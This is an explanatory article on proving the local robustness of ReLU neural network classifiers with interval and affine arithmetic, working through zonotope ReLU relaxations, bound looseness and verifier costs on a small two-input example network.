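# Certifying the robustness of deep neural networks with affine arithmetic and SMT solvers

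## What does it mean to certify a network's robustness around an input?

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes, such as kinds of animal. Training adjusts the numbers inside it until it sorts a large set of labelled examples well. Such a network can classify a photograph correctly and then change its answer when somebody alters the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Certifying a network's robustness around an input means proving that no alteration to that input below a stated size changes the network's answer. This is part of formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs mathematically. Two techniques for building such proofs are affine arithmetic, which computes with whole ranges of numbers at once, and SMT solving, which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution.

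### What the network computes

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. For an image, the first list contains the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the list z it receives by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, which gives Wz + b. Between layers, each number goes through an activation function. The most common one in this field is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

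Without the ReLUs, the layers would combine into a single matrix and a single list of constants. Because of the ReLUs, the network follows one linear formula until a ReLU's input crosses zero, then switches to another.

A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to show most of what follows:

- h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(h1) and a2 = ReLU(h2)
- y1 = a1 + 1.5 and y2 = a2

The first layer computes the same sum and difference used in the illustrations in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025). At the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 equal 1, so the scores are y1 = 2.5 and y2 = 1, and the network outputs class 1. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.8 gives the input (1, −0.8), where h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 1.8. The scores are then y1 = 1.7 and y2 = 1.8, so the network outputs class 2.

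### Adversarial examples

An altered input that flips the answer in this way is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong class. For every network and sample they tested, they found a change that did this and was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in one of their figures as an ostrich.

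*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as small but deliberately worst-case, and attributes their effect mainly to how close to linear the networks are. When a score is a weighted sum over thousands of pixels, tiny changes to each pixel in the direction of its weight add up to a large change in the score. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with what is still the standard example, in which a network recognises a picture of a panda but gets a second picture wrong, though a human eye cannot tell the two apart.

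### The property to prove

Proving that a network is robust to a "small change" requires a perturbation radius, ε, which is the largest change allowed to each input coordinate. This way of measuring distance is called the L-infinity norm. In two dimensions, the allowed inputs fill a square with sides of length 2ε centered on the original input. For an image with 784 pixels, they fill a 784-dimensional box. Other norms give other shapes, such as a disc for Euclidean distance in two dimensions.

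The second ingredient is the margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer. Local robustness at an input x is then the statement

margin(x′) > 0 for every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε.

A counterexample is an x′ in the region for which the statement is false. With many classes, a verifier (a program that tries to prove such statements) can consider the other classes one at a time and show that the correct class scores higher than each of them everywhere in the region. The small network has only one other class, and the margin is y1 − y2 = a1 − a2 + 1.5.

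Robustness around an input concerns only the surroundings of that input and does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. Singh and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust but nearly useless.

### Three distances on one line

Every correctly classified input has an exact radius, the largest ε below which no perturbed input changes the network's answer. For the small network, we can compute it by hand. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so |a1 − a2| is at most |h1 − h2|. Since h1 − h2 = 2·x2 and x2 stays within ε of zero, the margin is at least 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.75. The margin is exactly zero at (1, −0.75) and negative when x2 is slightly lower, so the exact radius is 0.75.

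For a network of realistic size nobody can do this by hand, and the general problem is hard enough that computers manage it only on fairly small networks. What one usually has is a bound from each side. An attack, meaning a program that searches for adversarial examples, gives an upper bound when it succeeds: the counterexample (1, −0.8) shows that the exact radius is at most 0.8. A proof gives a lower bound. A certified radius is an ε for which a verifier has proved that the answer does not change. The order is always

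0 ≤ certified radius ≤ exact radius ≤ distance to any known counterexample.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, add two conditions for a useful certified radius. It should be reasonably close to the exact radius, since a radius of zero is trivially valid, and it should be computable in a reasonable time.

The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares them on ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For networks trained ordinarily and those trained with adversarial examples, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances at which an attack succeeded. The exact radius lay in between, but the comparison alone does not show how much of the gap came from weak proofs and how much from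 a weak attack.

### Why a thousand good samples prove nothing

Testing many random inputs from the region does not prove robustness, because the samples can all miss the inputs that the network gets wrong. For the small network at ε = 0.76, just above its exact radius, the inputs that flip the answer form a thin strip along the lower edge of the square, covering about 0.44 per cent of its area. A hundred random samples will all miss this strip almost two times in three.

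That example has two dimensions, whereas the MNIST digit images that Szegedy and colleagues used have 784 pixels. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised their networks' error rates from 2.0–2.1 per cent to 2.2–2.6 per cent. Adversarial changes of about the same size raised the error rate to 100 per cent on the network they targeted. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as sitting in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Testing the extreme cases doesn't solve the problem either, because a box in 784 dimensions has about 10^236 corners and the worst input need not be at one of them.

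A cleverer search does better than random sampling, but as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes, an attack that fails at radius ε also does not guarantee that the model is safe at ε. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 networks with planted counterexamples. They trained the networks to resist attack everywhere else and discarded any planted counterexample that a strong attack could still find. This left 206 counterexamples that were known to exist but that the attacks had missed.

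### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never calls a network robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe a sound verifier as one that produces no false positives and a complete verifier as one that produces no false negatives. They also observe that an attack that always found a counterexample when one existed would be a complete verifier, because its failure would prove the network robust.

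A verifier must be sound, because an unsound certificate, like a failed attack, does not rule out a counterexample. Incompleteness is tolerable, but when a sound but incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness, the user does not learn whether the network has a counterexample in the region or the verifier's bounds are too loose.

The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this ranking. Under the rules that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the tool reporting a counterexample must prove its claim, because the organisers can feed that input to the network and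 check the output. A claim of robustness cannot be checked so quickly. Zhou and colleagues built their planted counterexamples for this reason, and used them to expose bugs in three well-established verifiers whose underlying methods are sound in theory.

### A first proof, by interval arithmetic

The simplest sound method replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the rules. Adding two intervals adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying an interval by a negative number multiplies both ends and swaps them. Applying ReLU to an interval applies it to each end, which is safe because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Each rule keeps every true value inside the interval, so the final interval contains every margin the network can produce over the region. If its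 lower end is positive, the network is robust there.

The table carries the small network through these rules at two radii.

| Quantity | At (1, 0) | Interval for ε = 0.3 | Interval for ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | [0.7, 1.3] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| x2 | 0 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [−0.4, 0.4] |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.2, 1.8] |
| a1 and a2 | 1 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.2, 1.8] |
| y1 | 2.5 | [1.9, 3.1] | [1.7, 3.3] |
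| y2 | 1 | [0.4, 1.6] | [0.2, 1.8] |
| Margin, by intervals | 1.5 | [0.3, 2.7] | [−0.1, 3.1] |
| Margin, true range | 1.5 | [0.9, 2.1] | [0.7, 2.3] |

The proof succeeds at ε = 0.3 but fails at ε = 0.4, although the true margin there never drops below 0.7. In general, each activation lies within 2ε of 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −4ε on a1 − a2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.5 − 4ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.375, half the exact radius.

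### Where the other half goes

Interval arithmetic loses precision at the subtraction, not at the ReLUs. At ε = 0.4, h1 and h2 stay positive over the whole square, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and the margin is 1.5 + 2·x2. The value of a1 reaches its minimum, 1 − 2ε, only when x1 = 1 − ε, while a2 reaches its maximum, 1 + 2ε, only when x1 = 1 + ε. Interval arithmetic combines these extremes as if they could occur together, because an interval records only a quantity's range, not which inputs the quantity depends on.

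This is the dependency problem, which appears whenever a variable occurs more than once in a calculation. Albarghouthi gives the simplest example: for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always zero. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) adds the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [−5, 9], but the x and y terms cancel, so the true range is [1, 3].

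The intervals become looser with depth, since each layer starts from the inflated intervals of the one before. Krukowski and colleagues prove this for a stack of random linear layers that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. With n neurons per layer, each layer widens the intervals by a factor of about 0.8·√n. For n = 100, they grow about eightfold per layer and about 32,000-fold over five layers, while the tightest box around the true outputs is only about eight times as wide as the input box, regardless of depth.

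Ignoring dependence causes problems in current verifiers too. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds difficult test cases from pairs of ReLUs that share an input s, such as ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s). This difference is never negative, but for s between −1 and 1, a verifier that treats the two terms as independent gets a lower bound of −1. With enough such pairs, the total error can exceed a large robustness margin.

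Interval arithmetic is still used because it takes little computation. Singh and colleagues note that many verifiers run it first to settle the easy cases. Interval arithmetic certifies their example network at a radius of 0.15 but not at 0.3.

Affine arithmetic and SMT solvers can both recover precision that interval arithmetic loses. Affine arithmetic tracks how quantities depend on each other by writing each one as a formula in shared unknowns, so common terms cancel when the calculation subtracts one quantity from another. For the small network, this raises the provable radius from 0.375 to about 0.68. An SMT solver treats each ReLU as either passing its input on or returning zero, and works through the combinations until it finds a counterexample or rules them all out.

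## How does affine arithmetic carry a region of inputs through a network?

A verifier that uses affine arithmetic writes each input coordinate as a formula in shared unknowns, applies the network's layers to these formulas, and computes a lower bound on the margin from the output formulas. Linear layers lose no precision, and a ReLU loses precision only when its input can take both negative and positive values within the region.

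### From computer graphics to neural networks

Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, devised the method for programs that draw curved surfaces. Such a program must repeatedly decide whether a surface passes through a given box, and intervals are often too wide to settle this. In one test, they traced a curve that enters 66 cells in a grid of small squares. The program made 847 evaluations and kept 180 cells that the curve does not enter when it used interval arithmetic, compared with 451 evaluations and four such cells when it used affine arithmetic.

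*Affine Arithmetic* (De Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2004) describes the method as tracking first-order correlations, the linear part of how each result depends on the inputs. That suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic is linear.

Affine arithmetic entered network verification in 2018 through abstract interpretation, a framework from the 1970s for proving properties of programs. Abstract interpretation replaces a set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, and replaces each operation with one that turns shapes into shapes without leaving out any true result. *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, applied this to networks with ReLU, convolutional and pooling layers, and let the user choose the kind of shape. In its example with four points in the plane, a box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, a zonotope (the shape that affine forms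 describe) contains seven, and a general polygon contains five. Tighter shapes take more computation, and zonotopes proved to be a workable compromise.

Later that year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) replaced AI2's slow treatment of ReLU with a short formula. The paper's verifier, DeepZ, handled networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. The formula is still in use, for example in the verifier described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025).

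### Affine forms

An affine form is a centre value plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = c0 + c1·e1 + c2·e2 + … + cn·en

Each noise symbol e1, e2, … is an unknown between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty. The coefficients c1, c2, … are fixed numbers that give the size of each source's effect on x. The form is largest when every noise symbol sits at the end of its range that matches the sign of its coefficient, and smallest when every one sits at the opposite end. Its range is therefore

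[c0 − r, c0 + r], where r = |c1| + |c2| + … + |cn|.

An interval [a, b] becomes the affine form (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)·e, where e is a new noise symbol.

Adding two forms means adding their centres and their coefficients for each noise symbol. Multiplying a form by a constant multiplies the centre and every coefficient, and adding a constant moves only the centre. For x between 0 and 1, the form is 0.5 + 0.5·e1, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly zero.

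Two quantities depend on each other when their forms share a noise symbol. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, give this pair as an example:

- x = 20 − 4·e1 + 2·e3 + 3·e4
- y = 10 − 2·e1 + e2 − e4

Here x lies in [11, 29] and y lies in [6, 14]. These ranges overlap, so the intervals alone can't show that x is always larger than y. Subtracting the affine forms gives x − y = 10 − 2·e1 − e2 + 2·e3 + 4·e4, whose range is [1, 19], so x is always larger. A robustness proof compares the scores of two classes in the same way.

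The method is sound because of a property that Stolfi and de Figueiredo call its fundamental invariant. For any input in the region, a single assignment of values to the noise symbols makes every form equal to the true value of its quantity. If every step of the calculation preserves this property, the final form for the margin equals the true margin under some assignment, so the true margin cannot fall below the form's lower end.

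### Linear layers lose nothing

A region with perturbation radius ε needs one noise symbol per input coordinate. For the small network at the input (1, 0), the inputs are x1 = 1 + ε·e1 and x2 = ε·e2, and these two forms describe the square of allowed inputs exactly. The first layer then gives

- h1 = x1 + x2 = 1 + ε·e1 + ε·e2
- h2 = x1 − x2 = 1 + ε·e1 − ε·e2

Both range over [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε], just as they did with intervals. But the forms also show that e1 moves h1 and h2 together and that e2 moves them apart. As long as ε is at most 0.5, neither h1 nor h2 can be negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and

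margin = a1 − a2 + 1.5 = 1.5 + 2ε·e2.

The e1 terms cancel, so the lower bound is 1.5 − 2ε, the true minimum. At ε = 0.4, the affine form gives the margin's true range, [0.7, 2.3]. Interval arithmetic gave [−0.1, 3.1], so it could not show that the margin was positive.

Any linear layer behaves this way, because Wz + b involves only multiples, sums and constants. Krukowski and colleagues analysed a stack of random linear layers in which intervals widen at every layer. Affine forms return the exact set of outputs for that stack, however deep it is.

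A convolutional layer is linear too, before its activation function is applied. It slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Gehr and colleagues rewrite this as multiplication by a matrix. A 2-by-2 grid fits into a 4-by-4 image at nine positions, so the matrix has nine rows and 16 columns. Each row holds the four weights in the columns of the pixels they multiply, and zeros everywhere else. In residual networks, a shortcut adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so the analysis only has to add their affine forms. Both forms contain the same noise symbols, so their shared terms still combine or cancel correctly.

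A verifier has to bound the difference between two scores, rather than each score separately, to benefit from the cancellation. At ε = 0.4, the ranges of y1 and y2 overlap even though y1 is always larger. PyRAT therefore adds a linear layer to the end of the network to compute the differences used in the property.

### The ReLU rule

A ReLU neuron whose input range [l, u] has l ≥ 0 is always active, so its output has the same affine form as its input. If u ≤ 0, the output is zero. Both results are exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no affine form can represent its output exactly, because the output follows one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones.

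AI2 handled an unstable neuron by cutting the zonotope in two where the neuron's input crosses zero. It set the neuron to zero in the negative part, left the positive part unchanged, and enclosed both parts in a new zonotope. Cutting a zonotope does not usually leave a zonotope, so the cut already adds false points, and the enclosure adds more. AI2 also had to process the neurons in a layer one at a time. Singh, Gehr and colleagues judged this method imprecise and slow.

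DeepZ instead uses a method from Comba and Stolfi that works for any nonlinear function. The method approximates the function with a straight line over the input's range, then adds a new noise symbol whose coefficient is at least the line's largest error. For an unstable ReLU with input h, the derivation takes three steps.

1. Draw the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is λ = u/(u − l). The graph of ReLU only bends upwards, so it never rises above this chord, and ReLU(h) ≤ λ·(h − l).
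2. Draw a parallel line through the origin, λ·h. The slope λ lies between 0 and 1, so for positive h the line is at most h, and for negative h it is below zero. Hence ReLU(h) ≥ λ·h.
3. The vertical distance between the two lines is −λ·l, or −ul/(u − l). Call half of this distance μ, so that μ = −ul/(2(u − l)). The line λ·h + μ runs midway between them, and the graph is never more than μ away from it.

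The output of the neuron is therefore

a = λ·h + μ + μ·e_new,

where e_new is a noise symbol that has not appeared before. For each h in the range, some value of e_new between −1 and 1 makes the equation exact, so the invariant survives. The two lines and the vertical sides at l and u form a parallelogram around the graph. Such an enclosure is a relaxation: it contains every true pair of input and output, and some false ones.

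The term λ·h contains all the noise symbols of h, scaled down by λ, so later layers can still cancel them. Later layers can also cancel e_new, because every neuron that takes a as input gets the same e_new, so (a + b) − a is still exactly b. This works only if the program computes the affine form of a once and reuses it. Comba and Stolfi warn that evaluating the same expression twice produces two separate noise symbols for one error, and these cannot cancel.

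The true value of e_new depends on h, and so on e1, e2 and the rest, but the rule discards this dependence. Every later step treats e_new as free to take any value between −1 and 1.

### Why this slope

Any slope s from 0 to 1 gives a valid parallelogram. The lower line still passes through the origin, and the upper line must lie on or above both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). If s is smaller than λ, the upper line touches (u, u), and the vertical distance between the lines is (1 − s)·u, which shrinks as s grows. If s is larger than λ, the upper line touches (l, 0), and the distance is −s·l, which grows with s. The distance is therefore smallest at s = λ = u/(u − l), where the two expressions are equal. The parallelogram's area is this distance times the fixed width u − l, so the same slope also gives the least area.

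Stolfi and de Figueiredo had stated the general principle that, for a function of one variable, the line with the smallest maximum error also gives the smallest enclosing parallelogram with vertical sides.

In the small network at ε = 0.7, each ReLU's input ranges from −0.4 to 2.4. The table compares three slopes for this range, each applied to both neurons.

| Slope | Area of the parallelogram | Lower bound on the margin |
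|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.72 | −0.9 |
| λ ≈ 0.857 | 0.96 | −0.043 |
| 1 | 1.12 | −0.3 |

A slope of zero discards all the shared noise symbols and gives the same result as interval arithmetic. The least-area slope gives the best margin in this network but may not in others. Singh and colleagues explain in their survey of abstract interpretation that no ReLU rule for zonotopes is best in every case, because the overlap of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so one cannot combine the strengths of two rules in a third. Minimising the area is a heuristic applied to one neuron at a time. Singh, Gehr and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but rejected this as requiring too much computation.

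The rule can give a wider range than interval arithmetic on a single neuron. At ε = 0.7, the form for a1 ranges from about −0.34 to 2.4, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. PyRAT runs interval arithmetic alongside the zonotopes and keeps the tighter of the two ranges. Newer methods loosen the requirement that the two lines be parallel. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses the same chord as the upper line but lets the lower line take any slope from 0 to 1.

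### The small network beyond ε = 0.5

Once ε exceeds 0.5, both neurons of the small network are unstable, with l = 1 − 2ε and u = 1 + 2ε. The width u − l is 4ε, so

λ = (1 + 2ε)/(4ε) and μ = (4ε² − 1)/(8ε).

Each neuron gets its own new noise symbol:

- a1 = λ·h1 + μ + μ·e3
- a2 = λ·h2 + μ + μ·e4

Subtracting removes the centres and e1, as before, and leaves

a1 − a2 = 2ελ·e2 + μ·e3 − μ·e4.

The size of this difference is at most 2ελ + 2μ, which simplifies to (4ε − 1)(2ε + 1)/(4ε). The proof succeeds if this bound is less than 1.5. Multiplying out gives 8ε² − 4ε − 1 < 0, which holds for every ε below (1 + √3)/4, or about 0.683. With interval arithmetic, the proof worked only up to 0.375, and the exact radius is 0.75.

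| ε | Range of h1 and h2 | Lower bound by intervals | Lower bound by affine forms | True minimum of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | [0.2, 1.8] | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | [0, 2] | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | [−0.2, 2.2] | −0.7 | 0.217 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | [−0.4, 2.4] | −0.9 | −0.043 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | [−0.6, 2.6] | −1.1 | −0.288 | −0.1 |

At ε = 0.7, the affine lower bound is about −0.043, which is inconclusive, although the network is robust at that radius. At ε = 0.8, the bound is also negative, but a counterexample exists.

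The bound at 0.7 is loose but still sound, which we can check on a particular input. The input (1, −0.7) corresponds to e1 = 0 and e2 = −1, and gives h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 1.7. Both are positive, so a1 = 0.3 and a2 = 1.7, and the true margin is 0.1. With λ ≈ 0.857 and μ ≈ 0.171, the form for a1 gives 0.3 when e3 = −0.75, and the form for a2 gives 1.7 when e4 is about 0.42. Both values lie between −1 and 1, as the derivation requires, and substituting them into the form for the margin gives the true value of 0.1.

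The example network in the survey by Singh and colleagues, which interval arithmetic could not certify at radius 0.3, has one stable and one unstable ReLU. Affine arithmetic puts the correct class's score in [0.56, 2.05] and the other score in [−1.05, 1.64]. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove robustness on their own. But the affine form for the difference between the scores has a lower bound of about 0.12, which is positive, so the network is robust at 0.3.

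### The calculation as a zonotope

Several affine forms that share noise symbols describe a set of points called a zonotope, with one coordinate per form. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same after a half-turn about its centre. Each noise symbol contributes a pair of parallel sides, or lengthens an existing pair if another symbol moves the point along the same line.

The first layer of the small network rotates and stretches the square of allowed inputs into a diamond in the (h1, h2) plane, centred on (1, 1), with corners 2ε directly to the left, right, above and below. Interval arithmetic replaces the diamond with the upright square around it, which has twice the area. The worst point of that square is its upper left corner, where h1 is smallest and h2 is largest. The diamond does not reach that corner, which is why the margin shrinks by 4ε with intervals but only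 2ε with affine forms.

At ε = 0.7, the left corner of the diamond sticks out past h1 = 0 and the bottom corner past h2 = 0. The ReLUs flatten these two corners against the axes, so the true set of activations is a hexagon. No zonotope rule can reproduce this hexagon exactly, because a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre and the hexagon is not. The rule instead produces an octagon that contains the hexagon, with one pair of sides for each of e1 to e4.

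The network changes its answer above the line a2 = a1 + 1.5. The hexagon lies entirely below this line, since a2 exceeds a1 by at most 1.4 within it. In the octagon, a2 exceeds a1 by up to 1.543, so a thin sliver crosses the line. The sliver contains only false points added by the relaxation, but the verifier cannot determine this from the octagon alone, so the proof fails.

### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

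Some networks use smooth activation functions in place of ReLU. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−t)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and tanh rises from −1 to 1 in the same way. Singh, Gehr and colleagues give one rule for both. For a function f on the range [l, u], the slope λ is the smaller of the gradients at the two ends. An S-shaped curve is steepest somewhere in the middle and flattens out on both sides, so on the whole range it is at least as steep as λ. The difference f(h) − λ·h therefore never decreases, which means that it is smallest at l and largest at u. This gives the form

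f(h) = λ·h + μ1 + μ2·e_new, with

- μ1 = ½·(f(u) + f(l) − λ·(u + l))
- μ2 = ½·(f(u) − f(l) − λ·(u − l))

For the sigmoid between −1 and 1, the rule gives 0.197·h + 0.5 with an error of at most 0.034. The output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)], here about [0.269, 0.731], so it is never wider than the range from interval arithmetic. The rule's parallelogram has the least area of all parallelograms that keep this range.

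PyRAT instead uses the slope of the chord between the two ends and measures how far the curve lies above and below it. On the same range, this gives a slope of 0.231 and an error of 0.007, but the output range grows slightly, to about [0.262, 0.738]. Which rule is better depends on whether later layers can cancel the noise symbols in h.

A sigmoid is never exactly straight, so every sigmoid neuron adds a noise symbol, whereas only unstable ReLU neurons do. Stolfi and de Figueiredo show that the error for a smooth function shrinks with the square of the input range, so halving a small range divides the error by about four. ReLU's error shrinks more slowly because of its kink at zero. For an input between −w and w, the error μ is w/4, so halving the range only halves the error.

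A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each small block of neurons. AI2 treated this as a choice between cases, one for each neuron that might be the largest, and cut and rejoined the zonotope as it did for ReLU. Lemesle and colleagues avoid the cuts with the identity

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b,

which holds because the ReLU returns a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. Repeating it in pairs covers larger blocks. An older version of the trick used three ReLUs for each pair, and two of these added needless noise symbols whenever the range of b contained zero.

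The identity works well on the first layer of the small network. The difference h1 − h2 is 2ε·e2, which ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the ReLU rule has λ = ½ and μ = ε/2. Adding h2 cancels e2 and gives

max(h1, h2) = 1 + ε/2 + ε·e1 + (ε/2)·e3.

Its range is [1 − ε, 1 + 2ε], which is exact because the larger of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is x1 + |x2|. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε].

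### Time and memory

An ordinary run of a network stores one number per neuron, and interval arithmetic stores two. An affine form stores a centre and up to one coefficient for every noise symbol so far. In a ReLU network, that is one symbol per input coordinate plus one per unstable neuron in the layers already behind. (A verifier that accounts for rounding error carries extra terms as well.)

If half the neurons are unstable in a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 1,000 neurons per layer, there are 784 + 2,000 = 2,784 noise symbols after four ReLU layers, and the forms of a single layer have about 2.8 million coefficients. The next linear layer multiplies its weight matrix by the column of centres and by each symbol's column of coefficients. Without shortcuts, this takes about 2,785 times as many multiplications as running that layer on one image.

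Comba and Stolfi showed that a calculation with m operations on inputs that involve n noise symbols takes time and memory at most proportional to m·(n + m), since each operation may add a symbol that all later forms carry. Applying the ReLU rule to a neuron takes time proportional only to the number of noise symbols in that neuron's form. The rule changes no other neuron's form, so a program can apply it to all the neurons in a layer in parallel.

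The running time also depends on the size of the region. DeepZ took longer at larger perturbation radii because a larger region makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol. Proofs are also less likely to succeed at larger radii.

PyRAT limits the growth by merging noise symbols once their number passes a threshold the user sets. A safe way to merge is to replace several terms of a form with one new term whose coefficient is the sum of their absolute values, so 0.1·e7 − 0.2·e8 becomes 0.3·e9. The form keeps its range but loses its link to every other form containing e7 or e8, so those terms can no longer cancel. Each form also needs a new symbol of its own, because sharing e9 between forms would imply a dependence that may not exist. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, merging therefore saves space only if it removes more than 1,000 old symbols at once. Lemesle and colleagues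 leave the threshold adjustable because the best balance between speed and precision varies from network to network.

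## Why do affine bounds become loose, and what tightens them?

At ε = 0.7, the margin of the small network never falls below 0.1, but affine arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.043. The gap of 0.143 comes from treating the errors of the two ReLUs as independent. In deeper networks, such errors also widen the ranges of later neurons, so more neurons become unstable and add their own errors. A verifier can partly tighten the bounds by tracking more of the dependencies between quantities, but this takes more time and memory.

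### Errors that cannot occur together

The affine form for the margin is lowest at e2 = −1, e3 = −1 and e4 = 1. When e3 = −1, a1 lies on the lower line of its parallelogram, which touches the ReLU graph only at h1 = 0. When e4 = 1, a2 lies on the chord, which meets the graph only at h2 = −0.4 and h2 = 2.4. But e2 = −1 makes h2 exactly 1.4 larger than h1, so h2 = 1.4 when h1 = 0. The true value of a2 is then 1.4, while its value on the chord is 1.543, and this difference accounts for the missing 0.143.

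The loss grows with ε because a larger region pushes more neurons' ranges across zero and gives each unstable neuron a wider range, and so a larger error. In the small network, when ε > 0.5, the gap between the affine bound and the true minimum is 1/2 − 1/(4ε), which is 0.083 at ε = 0.6 and 0.188 at ε = 0.8.

### How errors build up with depth

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses an example network with the same first layer as the small network. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 range over [−2, 2]. One neuron in the second layer computes g = a1 + a2 and applies another ReLU. The network's margin is ReLU(g) + 1.

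The true range of g is [0, 2], since g is a sum of two non-negative numbers. The affine ReLU rule gives g = 1 + e1 + ½·e3 + ½·e4, whose range is [−1, 3]. The verifier therefore treats g as unstable and adds another noise symbol, with coefficient 0.375. The true margin is at least 1, but affine arithmetic alone proves only that it is at least 0.25.

Running interval arithmetic alongside affine arithmetic, as PyRAT does, fixes this case because it shows that g is at least zero. It helps less in later layers, where the intervals are very wide. Each loose range makes the ranges after it looser, and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* says this build-up can be a serious problem for very deep networks.

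### Measured widths

In October 2024, Krukowski and colleagues compared interval arithmetic with affine arithmetic. They tested convolutional networks of three sizes on MNIST, the smallest of these also on the colour-image datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons on 8-by-8-pixel digits. They chose inputs near the boundary between two classes, applied a range of perturbation radii, and measured the widest output interval. The outputs were class probabilities, so an interval of width 1 includes every possible value and gives no information.

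Interval bounds reached that width even at moderate radii. On the medium and large MNIST networks, the affine widths stayed close to those of the smallest box around the outputs of 1,000 random inputs from the region. That box cannot extend beyond the true range, so the affine bounds were at least as close to the true range as to the box. The widths are reported only as curves on a logarithmic scale. Training the networks with interval bounds narrowed the difference between the methods, but larger training radii made it harder to reach good accuracy.

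The ReLU rule in these experiments was not the tightest available. Its slope is λ² instead of λ, so its error over the range [−1, 1] is 0.375 instead of 0.25. Krukowski and colleagues also tried doubleton arithmetic, which keeps accumulated errors in a separate, rotated coordinate system. The bounds were almost identical to those from affine arithmetic, but the running time grows with the cube of the largest layer's width and was unacceptable even for the small network on colour images.

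*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) reports output widths for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. With input intervals 0.02 wide, the outputs were on average 1,089 wide under interval arithmetic, and 9.35 and 1.20 wide under two versions of affine arithmetic. With input intervals 0.1 wide, the average was 5,385 for interval arithmetic, and 843 and 4.85 for the two affine versions. The affine versions use mathematically equivalent ReLU rules, so their widths should agree, and the paper does not explain why they don't. The figures therefore support the claim that affine bounds are tighter than interval bounds, but they are poor evidence of how much tighter.

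### Separate upper and lower lines

The affine ReLU rule forces the upper and lower lines to be parallel. The verifiers CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) drop this requirement. DeepPoly stores a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound for each neuron, written in terms of earlier neurons, instead of an affine form. For an unstable ReLU with input h in [l, u], the upper bound is the chord, λ·(h − l). The lower bound is either 0 or h, whichever encloses less area with the chord.

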